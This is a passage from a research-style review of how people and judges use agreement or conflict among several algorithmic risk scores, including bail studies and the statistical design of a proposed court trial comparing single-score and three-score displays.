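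In a larger panel of equally accurate, independent models, the strength of the combined evidence depends only on the margin of the vote. A 3–2 split is as strong as one model's result, so the majority has a 70% chance of being right if the odds were even at the start. That chance rises to 93% with a margin of three, from a 4–1 or 3–0 vote, and to 99% with a 5–0 vote. Shared errors would lower the 93% and 99% figures.

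### Counting the same evidence twice

To use agreement among models well, people have to allow for whatever the models share. Many don't, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) demonstrated it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by asking people to guess how many items were in an imaginary container.

Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these four numbers, and the best guess is their mean, 7.75. A second group saw A's 12 and the averages of A with B (10.5), A with C (11) and A with D (6). Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that 12 and B's estimate average 10.5 can work out that B's estimate is 9. But the mean of the four numbers the second group saw is 9.88, which counts A's estimate far too heavily.

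The instructions explained how the numbers arose, and participants answered test questions about this. The group that saw overlapping numbers still treated them, on average, as partly independent, though most individuals corrected for the overlap either completely or hardly at all. The mistake lowered the group's earnings, which averaged €10.25, compared with €12.92 for the group that saw independent numbers. Higher pay made little difference. On Enke and Zimmermann's measure of neglect, the median was 0.68 at normal pay and 0.65 at higher pay, compared with 0.05 or less for people who saw independent numbers.

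How the researchers presented the numbers mattered much more. With only two messages on the screen, people's neglect of the overlap essentially disappeared. Adding messages brought some of it back, even when the arithmetic was no harder. When the same people worked through both the overlapping and the independent version, the vast majority gave the right answer. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people can do the arithmetic but don't notice the problem.

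These results support showing a judge few scores and stating plainly what those scores have in common. But a judge has a harder task than the participants, who knew exactly how the numbers overlapped and could correct for it. No one at a bail hearing can remove the effect of a shared conviction record from two risk scores.

People also neglect correlation when they choose investments. In *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) gave people pairs of problems that offered the same possible returns but from assets with different correlations. The standard theory of choice under risk predicts the same decision in both problems, but people's decisions differed greatly between them.

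Professionals make this mistake too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

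A judge could easily do the same with a single score. Suppose the judge reads that a defendant has missed three court dates, concludes that he is a poor risk, and then sees a high score for his risk of missing court. The score seems to confirm the judge's conclusion, but it rests largely on the same three dates.

### Panels of one, three or five models

Only one of the experiments discussed here that show people several opinions used reoffending cases. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 260 Japanese crowd workers and gave each of them advice from one, three or five models on 50 cases. Some workers predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000, others whether a person would want to see a speed-dating partner again, and others whether a defendant in the COMPAS data from Florida would reoffend within two years. Between 27 and 29 people did the reoffending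 task with each panel size.

For each defendant, participants read eight facts, such as age, race and number of past offences, then made a prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw the models' predictions one at a time, each with a short explanation written by a language model, and made a final prediction. The models were decision trees from one random forest. Each was right about exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so they were competing models of the kind a developer might have to choose between.

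On the reoffending task, the number of models made no significant difference to accuracy, although the groups were so small that a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% with one model to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Accuracy with five models was not significantly higher than with one on any task.

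If the models' errors had been independent, a person who always followed the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three models and 84% with five. Trees from one forest share many errors, so the real majorities were probably less accurate. But participants also missed much of the accuracy they could have gained by following the majority, as their responses to unanimous and split panels show.

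### Unanimous and split panels

The table covers the reoffending cases in which a participant's first prediction differed from the prediction of the model, or of most of the models. It shows how often participants switched to the model or majority prediction and how often their final prediction was right.

| Panel | Vote | Switched | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | – | 33% | 49% |
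| Three models | 3–0 | 56% | 53% |
| Three models | 2–1 | 28% | 47% |
| Five models | 5–0 | 67% | 67% |
| Five models | 4–1 | 38% | 37% |
| Five models | 3–2 | 21% | 45% |

People paid attention to the vote. With three models, they were twice as likely to switch when the panel was unanimous as when it was split. A 3–2 vote influenced them less than a single model did, although the two are equally strong evidence when the models are independent. That comparison is only suggestive, because different people saw different panels.

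Unanimity made people more likely to follow the panel, whether it was right or wrong. With three models, participants who started out wrong switched to a correct majority's answer 54% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 31% when it was split. Participants who started out right kept their answer against a wrong majority 42% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 75% when it was split. The two effects roughly offset each other, and final accuracy did not differ significantly (53% versus 47%).

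People followed a 4–1 majority of models less than a unanimous one, so Tsuchiya and Baba see a lone dissenter as a useful check on conformity. On the reoffending task, however, resisting the majority was usually a mistake. Participants who started out wrong switched to a correct 4–1 majority 35% of the time, and those who started out right kept their answer against an incorrect one 50% of the time. Their overall accuracy in these disagreements was 37%, which implies that the majority was right in about 87% of them (0.87 × 35% + 0.13 × 50% ≈ 37%). This estimate is rough because the published rates are averages over participants, some of whom had few such cases. But it suggests that always following the four models would have more than doubled people's accuracy in these disagreements.

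People's confidence also varied with how much the models agreed. On a scale from 0 to 6, it rose from 3.57 to 3.91 after a 5–0 vote on a defendant, stayed level after a 4–1 vote and fell from 3.54 to 3.13 after a 3–2 vote. Accuracy did not significantly improve after 3–2 votes, so losing confidence was at least reasonable.

It is hard to tell how much of this was social pressure and how much was a reasonable judgment that the majority was more likely to be right. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", which fits either explanation. Among people who saw five models on the reoffending task, those who felt more pressure from the models also switched more. Tsuchiya and Baba gave another 88 participants a panel of three models with human faces, names and a chatty tone, and found no change in accuracy or in how often people followed the advice.

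The models' votes also weren't assigned at random. The cases on which the models were unanimous were probably easier than those on which they split. People may have changed their answers partly because a second look at an easy case showed them their mistake.

### Agreement that carries no information

In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, unanimity was a good sign that the models were right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested what people do when agreement doesn't indicate whether the advice is right. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system. The system assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the assessment based on both, and half also saw the two separate ones.

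Each participant judged 16 cars. The photograph and specification verdicts agreed on half and disagreed on the other half. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time in both halves. A participant therefore had no reason to trust the system more when the two verdicts agreed.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts agree:** followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
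| **Parts agree:** rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Parts conflict:** followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| **Parts conflict:** rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the system more when they could see that its parts agreed, whether the system was right or wrong, but seeing the parts conflict had no effect. Following the system more still raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on the cars where the parts agreed, because the system was right three times out of four. If it had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy.

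Half of the participants also received written explanations of the advice. The explanations made people follow correct advice more often but did not measurably change how often they rejected wrong advice. Accuracy was highest, at 66.9%, when people received both explanations and separate verdicts, but they would have reached 75% by always following the system.

The study's results for wrong advice come from only 16 cars, eight on which the parts agreed and eight on which they conflicted, so a few odd listings could have affected those results. Mishra and colleagues also can't tell whether people who were shown a conflict ignored it or never looked at the separate verdicts.

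### Second opinions that conflict with the first

Other experiments found that conflicting advice does change decisions, though not always for the better. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked American crowd workers to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave an answer for each of 20 reviews, and 15 of its answers were correct. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another crowd worker's opinion on every review.

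The second opinions made people less likely to follow the model when it was wrong (over-reliance), but more likely to reject it when it was right (under-reliance). When the second opinions came from workers who mostly agreed with the model, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so these changes roughly cancelled out and accuracy did not change significantly.

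The same second opinions could have helped if the model had been less accurate. If people responded the same way, second opinions would start to help once the model was wrong more than about 34% of the time. The best linear COMPAS model that Marx and colleagues found was wrong about 33% of the time, so on these figures a second opinion about reoffending would neither help nor hurt much. This extrapolates a long way from film reviews, but it shows why a court can't assume that trusting a score less leads to better decisions.

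Participants also responded strongly to poor second opinions. One group saw the opinions of workers who agreed with the model on only 30% of reviews. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that those workers were right about only 42% of the reviews, worse than guessing. When one of them disagreed with the model, the model was still right about 74% of the time, almost the same as its usual 75%. Yet reliance on the model fell furthest in this group. Participants didn't know how good the workers were, and apparently took the frequent disagreement as a sign that the model was unreliable.

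In the second experiment, 516 people saw the same kinds of opinions, and the researchers told some of them that the opinions came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference. The "other model" was really a person who made human mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the errors of a real second model.

The participants also worked too fast to have read the material. The median time for the whole first experiment was 176 seconds, and it included 20 reviews of nearly 300 words each. The results probably describe how people use advice when they have barely looked at the case, and a busy court might come worryingly close to that condition.

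Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, used two real models and showed people the arguments for both sides. Their 178 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In general, the main model classified about 87% of reviews correctly and the alternative about 79%. But the researchers used 20 reviews on which the models disagreed, and the main model classified only 12 of those correctly.

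Some participants saw the main model's prediction with the words that supported it highlighted. Others also saw a second model's opposite prediction, with its own supporting words highlighted. People who saw both models followed the main one less often when it was wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly. Highlighting the words for and against a prediction from the main model alone did not have the same effect. The effect seems to have depended on another model reaching the opposite conclusion.

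A further 45 people did the task without any model and were right 61% of the time. People who saw one model with its explanation agreed with that model much more than this unaided group did. People who saw both models agreed with the main model about as much as the unaided group did. That is close to what the benchmark predicts, because a conflict between two similarly accurate models should leave people deciding roughly as they would have without either. Accuracy didn't improve because the conflict removed the main model's influence but gave people no way to tell which model was right.

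### Second opinions on request

Lu and colleagues thought second opinions might help more if people saw them only when they wanted to. In a third experiment, with 336 participants, some people could press a button on each review to request another worker's opinion. Only 34% to 39% of them ever did. Across everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose and over-reliance did not fall significantly.

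Results were better for some of the people who used the button. Lu and colleagues matched the 31 participants who had requested opinions from workers who mostly agreed with the model to similar people who had no button. Over-reliance was 47% among the requesters and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in under-reliance. Accuracy was 73% among the requesters and 69% among their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 people whose second opinions came from workers who mostly disagreed with the model, under-reliance rose as before.

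This is weak evidence, because the comparison was exploratory and the people who asked for help may have differed from their matches in ways the researchers didn't measure. The 31 participants also asked for a second opinion only slightly more often when the model was wrong (51% of reviews) than when it was right (47%).

A court would also have reason to hesitate before showing judges a second score only on request, because a defendant's chance of benefiting from it would then depend on which judge heard the case.

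### Why the experiments seem to contradict each other

Mishra and colleagues found that agreement matters but conflict doesn't, while Lu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In Lu's first experiment, people were no more likely to follow the model on a review when a second opinion agreed with it than when there was no second opinion. The studies differ mainly in what people saw.

| Study | What people saw | Effect of agreement | Effect of conflict |
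|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Each model's verdict in turn | More switching to the panel's view | Less switching and lower confidence |
| Lu and colleagues | One main verdict and one second opinion | No increase in reliance | Less reliance, whether the model was right or wrong |
| Reingold and colleagues | Two opposite verdicts with explanations | Not tested | Less reliance on the main model |
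| Mishra and colleagues | A combined verdict and its two parts | More reliance, whether the system was right or wrong | None |

The most likely reason the studies differ over conflict is that Mishra's participants always saw a combined verdict. Because it already took both parts into account, they may have felt that the system had resolved the conflict, whereas people in the other studies had to resolve it themselves. No experiment has compared the two displays directly. A court report that gives the mean of three scores first and the separate scores underneath resembles Mishra's display, so a judge might follow the mean and ignore the spread.

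The different findings on agreement are harder to explain. Lu and colleagues suggest that people judged the model's general quality by how often the second opinions agreed with it. If so, frequent conflicts could have lowered trust even on reviews without one. But Mishra's participants saw conflicts on half the cars, and agreement still reassured them.

Perhaps the kind of source matters. A stranger's opinion on a film review may seem to add little, whereas photographs and specifications look like separate evidence about a car. But both verdicts came from the same language model and could share its mistakes. If this explanation is right, people are most easily reassured when sources look different, even if they aren't independent. Three instruments with different names and makers, all built on the same conviction record, would look different without being independent.

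Tsuchiya and Baba's result doesn't settle the question, because they compared unanimous panels with split ones rather than with a single model on the same cases. Some of the gap between 56% and 28% could come from split votes discouraging people.

The studies agree more about accuracy. None clearly showed that seeing a conflict helped people work out which side was right. When accuracy improved after a split vote, as with 2–1 and 4–1 panels, people had moved towards a majority that was usually right.

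### What carries over to judges

The arithmetic of agreement applies to judges too. They are probably also prone to correlation neglect. The radiologists treated overlapping information as independent despite their training and experience, and a judge who has read the file before seeing the scores is in much the same position. The radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, but studies of judges are needed to determine whether judges do the same with scores.

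The size of the effects almost certainly doesn't carry over to judges. Crowd workers in Japan switched on 56% of unanimous cases, but that is very little evidence of how often a judge in Wisconsin would. The participants had no experience with defendants, heard no lawyers and faced no consequences. They also predicted what would happen, whereas a judge decides what to do about it.

Responsibility could make judges either less or more likely to follow the models. In the experiment, people relied more on their own judgement when the subject was crime. With a single model, they switched in 33% of disagreements about reoffending and 54% of those about income, and one participant explained that they "couldn't let the AI take responsibility". A judge, who is responsible for a real decision, might switch even less often. But a judge might also find it hard to go against a unanimous panel, because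 anyone could point to the models' agreement afterwards if a released defendant committed a serious crime.

Expertise may help people reject wrong advice. In Mishra's experiment, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to reject the system's wrong verdicts, although the researchers had excluded professional dealers. But buyers can learn about cars by owning them, whereas judges often don't find out what happened to the people they released and never find out what a detained person would have done if released.

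In a hearing, a lawyer can also tell the judge that two scores rely on the same old conviction. People in the experiments mostly had no such help, though Enke and Zimmermann did help them by drawing their attention to the overlap. A lawyer could point out the overlap only if the report listed the shared inputs.

None of these experiments on showing people several opinions used percentages like 28%, 41% and 55%. Participants saw verdicts such as "will reoffend" or "overpriced", which don't show whether conflicting opinions are close or far apart. People might handle percentages better, since they can see that 39% and 41% are close, or they might just count how many scores are above the threshold.

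The number of models that agree could badly mislead a court if the models are near-duplicates. If a report said that all 78 of Singh and Castillo's checklists class a prisoner as high risk, the result would seem almost certain, even though the checklists mostly make the same mistakes. It would be safer to leave out the count and say how often such unanimous results were right.

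## How judges use risk scores and how to test a display of several

No published trial appears to have shown sitting judges several conflicting scores for the same defendant. The nearest evidence comes from studies of judges who saw a single score and from field experiments with other professionals.

### The closest field experiment

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied admissions officers at a selective American university. The researchers trained two models to predict which applicants the university would admit, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. For each of 19,545 applications, the officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

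When the models disagreed about an applicant, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model hardly affected decisions. The experiment rules out a large effect, but not one that would matter to applicants. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an increase of 1.1 points would have raised their chances by about a quarter.

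The officers saw one score and had no sign that another model disagreed, and the university attached no consequence to any particular score. A bail judge who sees three scores and has a 40% threshold might respond quite differently.

### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence on judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judicial officers called commissioners hold the first hearing after an arrest. They choose between cash bail, which the person must deposit to leave jail, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers made the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) available in a randomly chosen half of these hearings, along with a recommendation based on its scores. The lawyers on both sides saw it too.

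*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner didn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

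These changes had no detectable effect on new criminal activity, which followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

An analysis of interim data from 1,891 first arrests shows how decisions could change while the totals stayed the same. The table uses figures from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

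| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Decision was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Decision was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged. It led to stricter decisions for some people and more lenient ones for others. A study that measured only overall use would have missed these changes.

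The first column also shows that decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases in which nobody at the hearing had seen it. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of influence. If a court reports that judges follow the instrument three times out of four, most of that agreement may be coincidence.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following the recommendation every time would have been less accurate than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. The later analysis found no significant effect on accuracy for either sex.

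Danser and colleagues offer two likely but uncertain explanations for the unchanged outcomes. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with different risk scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. Cash bail may also have deterred almost nobody. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. If so, even a perfect score could have done little good, because the choice between the two rarely changed how people behaved.

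### Kentucky, Virginia and the quality of overrides

Most other studies of real courts compare decisions before and after the courts began using an instrument, or compare judges with one another. They cover more places than the Dane County trial but can't separate the instrument's effect as cleanly from other changes.

According to Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), a 2018 evaluation by the economist Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support for the tool waned. Lee and colleagues describe another Kentucky study, by Albright, of a reform that tied a default bail decision to the risk score. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

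Virginia introduced an instrument in 2003 to steer low-risk people away from prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges responded to it by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The hoped-for gains in public safety didn't appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that being married or employed was associated with a more lenient sentence than the instrument recommended, and being Black with a longer one.

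Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They had to assume that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This assumption could be wrong if judges imprisoned people for good reasons that the score left out.

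Overriding a risk score isn't always a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges who were randomly assigned cases, and found that some of them did better than the algorithm's recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the more successful judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or with aggravating circumstances on file. The less successful ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will miss court or be arrested. Esthappan reports that the same research found judges overrode the scores more harshly after a shocking local event, such as the arrest of an unrelated released defendant for a violent crime.

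Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found little sign that judges follow the scores blindly. In a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, Viljoen and colleagues estimated a larger effect, but they rated the evidence as weak, and more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Their odds ratio for incarceration was 0.63, which would lower a rate of 30% to about 21%.

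### How a score changes the weighing of a case

Two experiments suggest that a score can alter a judge's decision by making risk seem more important than other considerations, even when it doesn't alter the judge's estimate of the risk.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave each of 340 judges one of four written cases to sentence, in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020). The defendant had committed a drug offence, according to Palo Alto University's *the role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*. The cases differed only in whether he was poor or affluent and whether the file contained risk assessment information. That information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one, although it was the same for both.

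The researchers suggest that a judge thinking about blame may see poverty as a partial excuse, while a judge thinking about future crime may see it as a danger sign. Adding a risk score could shift a judge's attention from blame to future crime. The experiment used real judges but gave them written cases with no real defendant.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate people's estimate of the risk in each case from the decision that followed. They asked 2,140 lay people either to make simulated bail decisions or to decide on government loans for home improvements, to see whether people with the same estimate decided differently when they had a risk assessment.

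The risk assessment made people's predictions more accurate, but in the bail task it also made them respond more strongly to each increase in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, it made people more cautious at every level of risk and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. Green and Chen argue that a shift like this amounts to a policy change that no legislature has approved. Their participants weren't judges, who have settled habits and legal duties, so the size of the shift in a courtroom is unknown.

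### Why professionals cite some scores and ignore others

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges who handled bail in four large American courts. Many doubted the scores but used them anyway, especially when they were short of time. One judge described running into court, opening the file and going straight to the score. Hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five.

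The judges also used scores to defend their decisions in public. Most hearings that Esthappan watched in one court began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the decisions. When a score didn't support the decision a judge wanted to make, the judge would say "despite" the score and then give a moral assessment of the case. One judge admitted to citing the score as a justification when a victim wanted someone locked up and the judge did not. Others feared seeing their names in the newspaper if someone they released hurt somebody, but had no similar fear about detaining a person who would have caused no trouble.

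Interviews can show that judges use scores selectively, but not how often. The best source for a more detailed record of what people do with a score is a study of child protection in Douglas County, Colorado. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

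Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their view and moved on, but they dismissed scores in the middle. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another team treated an 8 as unimportant. Similarly, a judge in Esthappan's study said bail scores seemed most useful when they were very high or very low.

When a score contradicted the team's view, caseworkers usually explained it away. They said, for example, that the algorithm put too much weight on old records or didn't account for help the family was already getting. Some of these objections were reasonable, since the score used no information from the new report. But Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone criticise a score that matched the team's view. They found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and in both the team looked further instead of closing the case.

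The screen also showed the predicted rate of removal for each score, but the caseworkers talked only about the score itself, a number from 1 to 20. A court therefore can't assume that judges will use a percentage just because the report contains one.

A newer trial had better results. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) gave supervisors in Northampton County a score for some of 4,752 child referrals, chosen at random, over 14 months. For the children at highest risk, the score led to more services and foster placements and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Little changed for children at lower risk, and racial gaps didn't widen.

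Timing is one possible reason for the difference. In Northampton County the score arrived with the case records, whereas the Douglas County teams were supposed to look at it after reaching a first view, which they may then have wanted to defend. This is only a guess, because the counties also used different tools and staff, but it matters for any court that plans to have judges record a first view before they see the scores.

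### What to expect when scores conflict

These studies suggest several predictions about conflicting scores. They are inferences from evidence about single scores, and a trial could prove any of them wrong.

Judges will most likely cite whichever score fits their first view. A judge who sees a single score that contradicts that view has to accept it, ignore it or explain it away. Given scores of 28%, 41% and 55%, most judges could find one that supports their view. If this is right, showing all three scores will change the reasons judges give more than the decisions they make.

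Judges may also pay little attention to the middle score. Instrument B's 41% is close to the threshold and looks uninformative, much like a 12 out of 20. A judge who skips it sees only 28% and 55%, so the instruments seem to disagree more than they do.

Fear of publicity could lead judges to give the highest score more weight. If a judge releases the defendant and he commits a serious crime, a reporter could write that one of the court's own instruments had put the risk at 55%. A single score of 28% would have given the judge some protection from criticism. The low score could still help a judge who wants to release someone against a victim's wishes, but the interviews suggest that the pressure towards detention is stronger.

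A conflict between scores could also widen the gap between rich and poor defendants. Instrument C gives a higher score partly because of unstable housing. If scores turn a judge's attention from blame to danger, as the experiment with 340 judges suggests, a report that names housing as the reason for a high score could strengthen that shift. The same explanation could help a defendant who has since found a home, so the gap could easily widen or narrow.

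Finally, any effect will probably be small and may fade. In Dane County, a single score changed the balance of agreement by less than six points, and in Kentucky and Virginia, judges' interest declined. The experiments that gave lay people several models produced much larger changes, but those participants had no established way of deciding such cases.

### Choosing the arms of a trial

A court could first test the formats on written cases, which would put no real defendant at risk. Skeem and colleagues recruited 340 judges, so an experiment of that size is feasible. Each judge could decide several cases with conflicting scores, shown in randomly assigned formats. This would identify formats that judges misread. Written cases wouldn't reproduce the conditions of a five-minute hearing with a reporter in the room, so the best one or two formats would still need testing in court.

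The court trial needs at least two arms:

- In the single-score arm, the judge sees one of the three scores, drawn at random for each defendant.
- In the three-score arm, the judge sees all three, with a short explanation of why they differ.

The random draw in the single-score arm comes from the admissions experiment. Comparing defendants whose judge saw A's score with those whose judge saw C's shows how much a score's value affects decisions. Comparing the two arms shows the effect of telling judges that the scores conflict. Suppose judges detain 24% of defendants when they see only A's score, 34% when they see only C's, and 29% when they see all three. Then single scores influence judges, and showing all three stops detention from depending on which score was drawn. If all three figures were about 29%, the scores would have little effect in either format.

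The design is acceptable only if the instruments are about equally accurate. Lee and colleagues make the same point about applicants, none of whom got a score from a model known to be worse. A defence lawyer could still object that the court showed the judge 55% while holding a score of 28% for the same person. The usual reply is that judges ordinarily see only one score too, but in ordinary practice nobody calculates the other, so the reply is weaker once the court has it on file. A more cautious trial would use the court's existing instrument for everyone in the single-score arm. That trial could still test the effect of disclosure, but not the effect of the score's value.

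The trial could also have the judge record a first view before opening the scores in a random half of the three-score cases. The court could then check whether judges cite the score nearest to their first view, and whether recording one makes them harder to persuade. Recording a first view in every case would answer only the first question, because the court would have no cases without one for comparison.

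### Outcomes and the problem of detained people

The main outcome should be whether the defendant is still in jail a few days after the hearing. The bail decision doesn't determine this, because some people pay cash bail and go home, while others given a signature bond stay in jail because another authority wants them held. The researchers should also record which scores the judge mentioned, how long the hearing took, and whether detention shifted from lower-risk to higher-risk people. The Dane County figures show that such a shift can happen while total detention stays flat.

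New arrests are a poor choice for the trial's main outcome. If a new display changed 5.6% of bail decisions, and those decisions affected new arrests for only 5% of people, the arrest rate would move by about 0.28 percentage points at most. Detecting that change from a baseline rate of 27% would take nearly 400,000 cases in each arm. Detention prevents arrests more directly than bail does, so the effect could be larger, but the trial still shouldn't depend on detecting it.

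Judging whether decisions improved is also difficult, because nobody can know what detained people would have done if released. The court can count releases that went wrong but not unnecessary detentions. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can get around part of this. Suppose each arm has 1,000 defendants.

| | One score | Three scores |
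|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 730 |
| Released, then a new arrest | 140 | 145 |
| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 585 |

Let N be the number of people in each arm who would have no new arrest if released. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both arms. The number of unnecessary detentions is N − 560 in the first arm and N − 585 in the second, so the second arm has about 25 fewer, whatever N is.

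So the three-score display led to 25 fewer unnecessary detentions and 5 more releases that ended in an arrest. A court that considers a wrongful release 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful detention would count this as a clear gain, because the 5 extra releases would be as bad as 7.5 wrongful detentions, far fewer than the 25 avoided. With real data, the court would also have to check that differences this small weren't due to chance.

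The method assumes that the display affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, a judge told a defendant that three instruments had rated him as dangerous and the warning itself changed his behaviour. It also measures only the difference between the arms, so the total number of unnecessary detentions remains unknown.

### Randomising cases or judges

The simplest method is to randomise case by case, so that the same judge sees one score in some cases and three in others. This makes the two groups of cases comparable even though judges differ greatly from one another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) matched similar cases and found that the same judge decided them the same way 76% of the time, while two different judges did so about 55% of the time. One pair of judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

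The drawback is that seeing a score in some cases can affect how a judge decides others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that in the Dane County data they used, one judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. A judge who gets a score half the time may ignore it to treat everyone alike. Suppose a judge starts using a score only after seeing it in more than 60% of cases. A trial that shows it in 50% would then find no effect, although full adoption would have one.

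Raji and Liu describe two other ways one case can affect the next. Judges may stop responding after too many high-risk results, because they can detain or supervise only so many people. They may also lose trust after seeing the instrument make mistakes. Showing several scores adds another problem, because a judge who has learned from the three-score reports how often the instruments conflict will still remember this when the next file contains a single score.

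Randomly assigning each judge to one arm avoids this mixing, but differences between judges then become differences between the arms. Raji and Liu point to a two-level design, in which the share of cases shown with the new display varies by judge, such as none, half or all. This would show directly whether seeing the display in only some cases weakens its effect.

A less demanding compromise is to have each judge use one display for several months and then switch to the other, with the order assigned at random. Each judge's decisions with one display can then be compared with the same judge's decisions with the other. The first period gives the clearest result, because judges who start with three scores will carry that experience into the second.

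### How many cases the trial needs

The number of cases per arm needed to detect a change from a rate of p₁ to a rate of p₂ is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall in detention from 30% to 25%:

- p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.
- p₂(1 − p₂) is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.
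- (p₁ − p₂)² is 0.05², or 0.0025.
- n is 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250.

These must be cases in which the display could make a difference. If the instruments conflict over 30% of defendants, as the RisCanvi models did, the court needs about 4,200 hearings per arm to find 1,250 conflicts. It has to calculate all three scores for every defendant, including those whose judge sees only one, so that it can identify the conflicts in both arms.

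Analysing every hearing together would require a much larger trial, because a five-point fall among 30% of defendants is a fall of only 1.5 points overall. Detecting a fall that small takes about 14,400 hearings per arm.

Randomising judges raises the numbers much further, because cases before the same judge resemble one another. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of relevant cases per judge and ρ is the share of the variation in detention that comes from differences between judges. If judges' detention rates have a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 30%, ρ is 0.1² / 0.21, or about 0.05. With 100 conflict cases per judge, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95.

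| Design | Conflict cases per arm | Hearings per arm | Judges per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise cases, analyse only conflicts | 1,250 | 4,200 | Any number |
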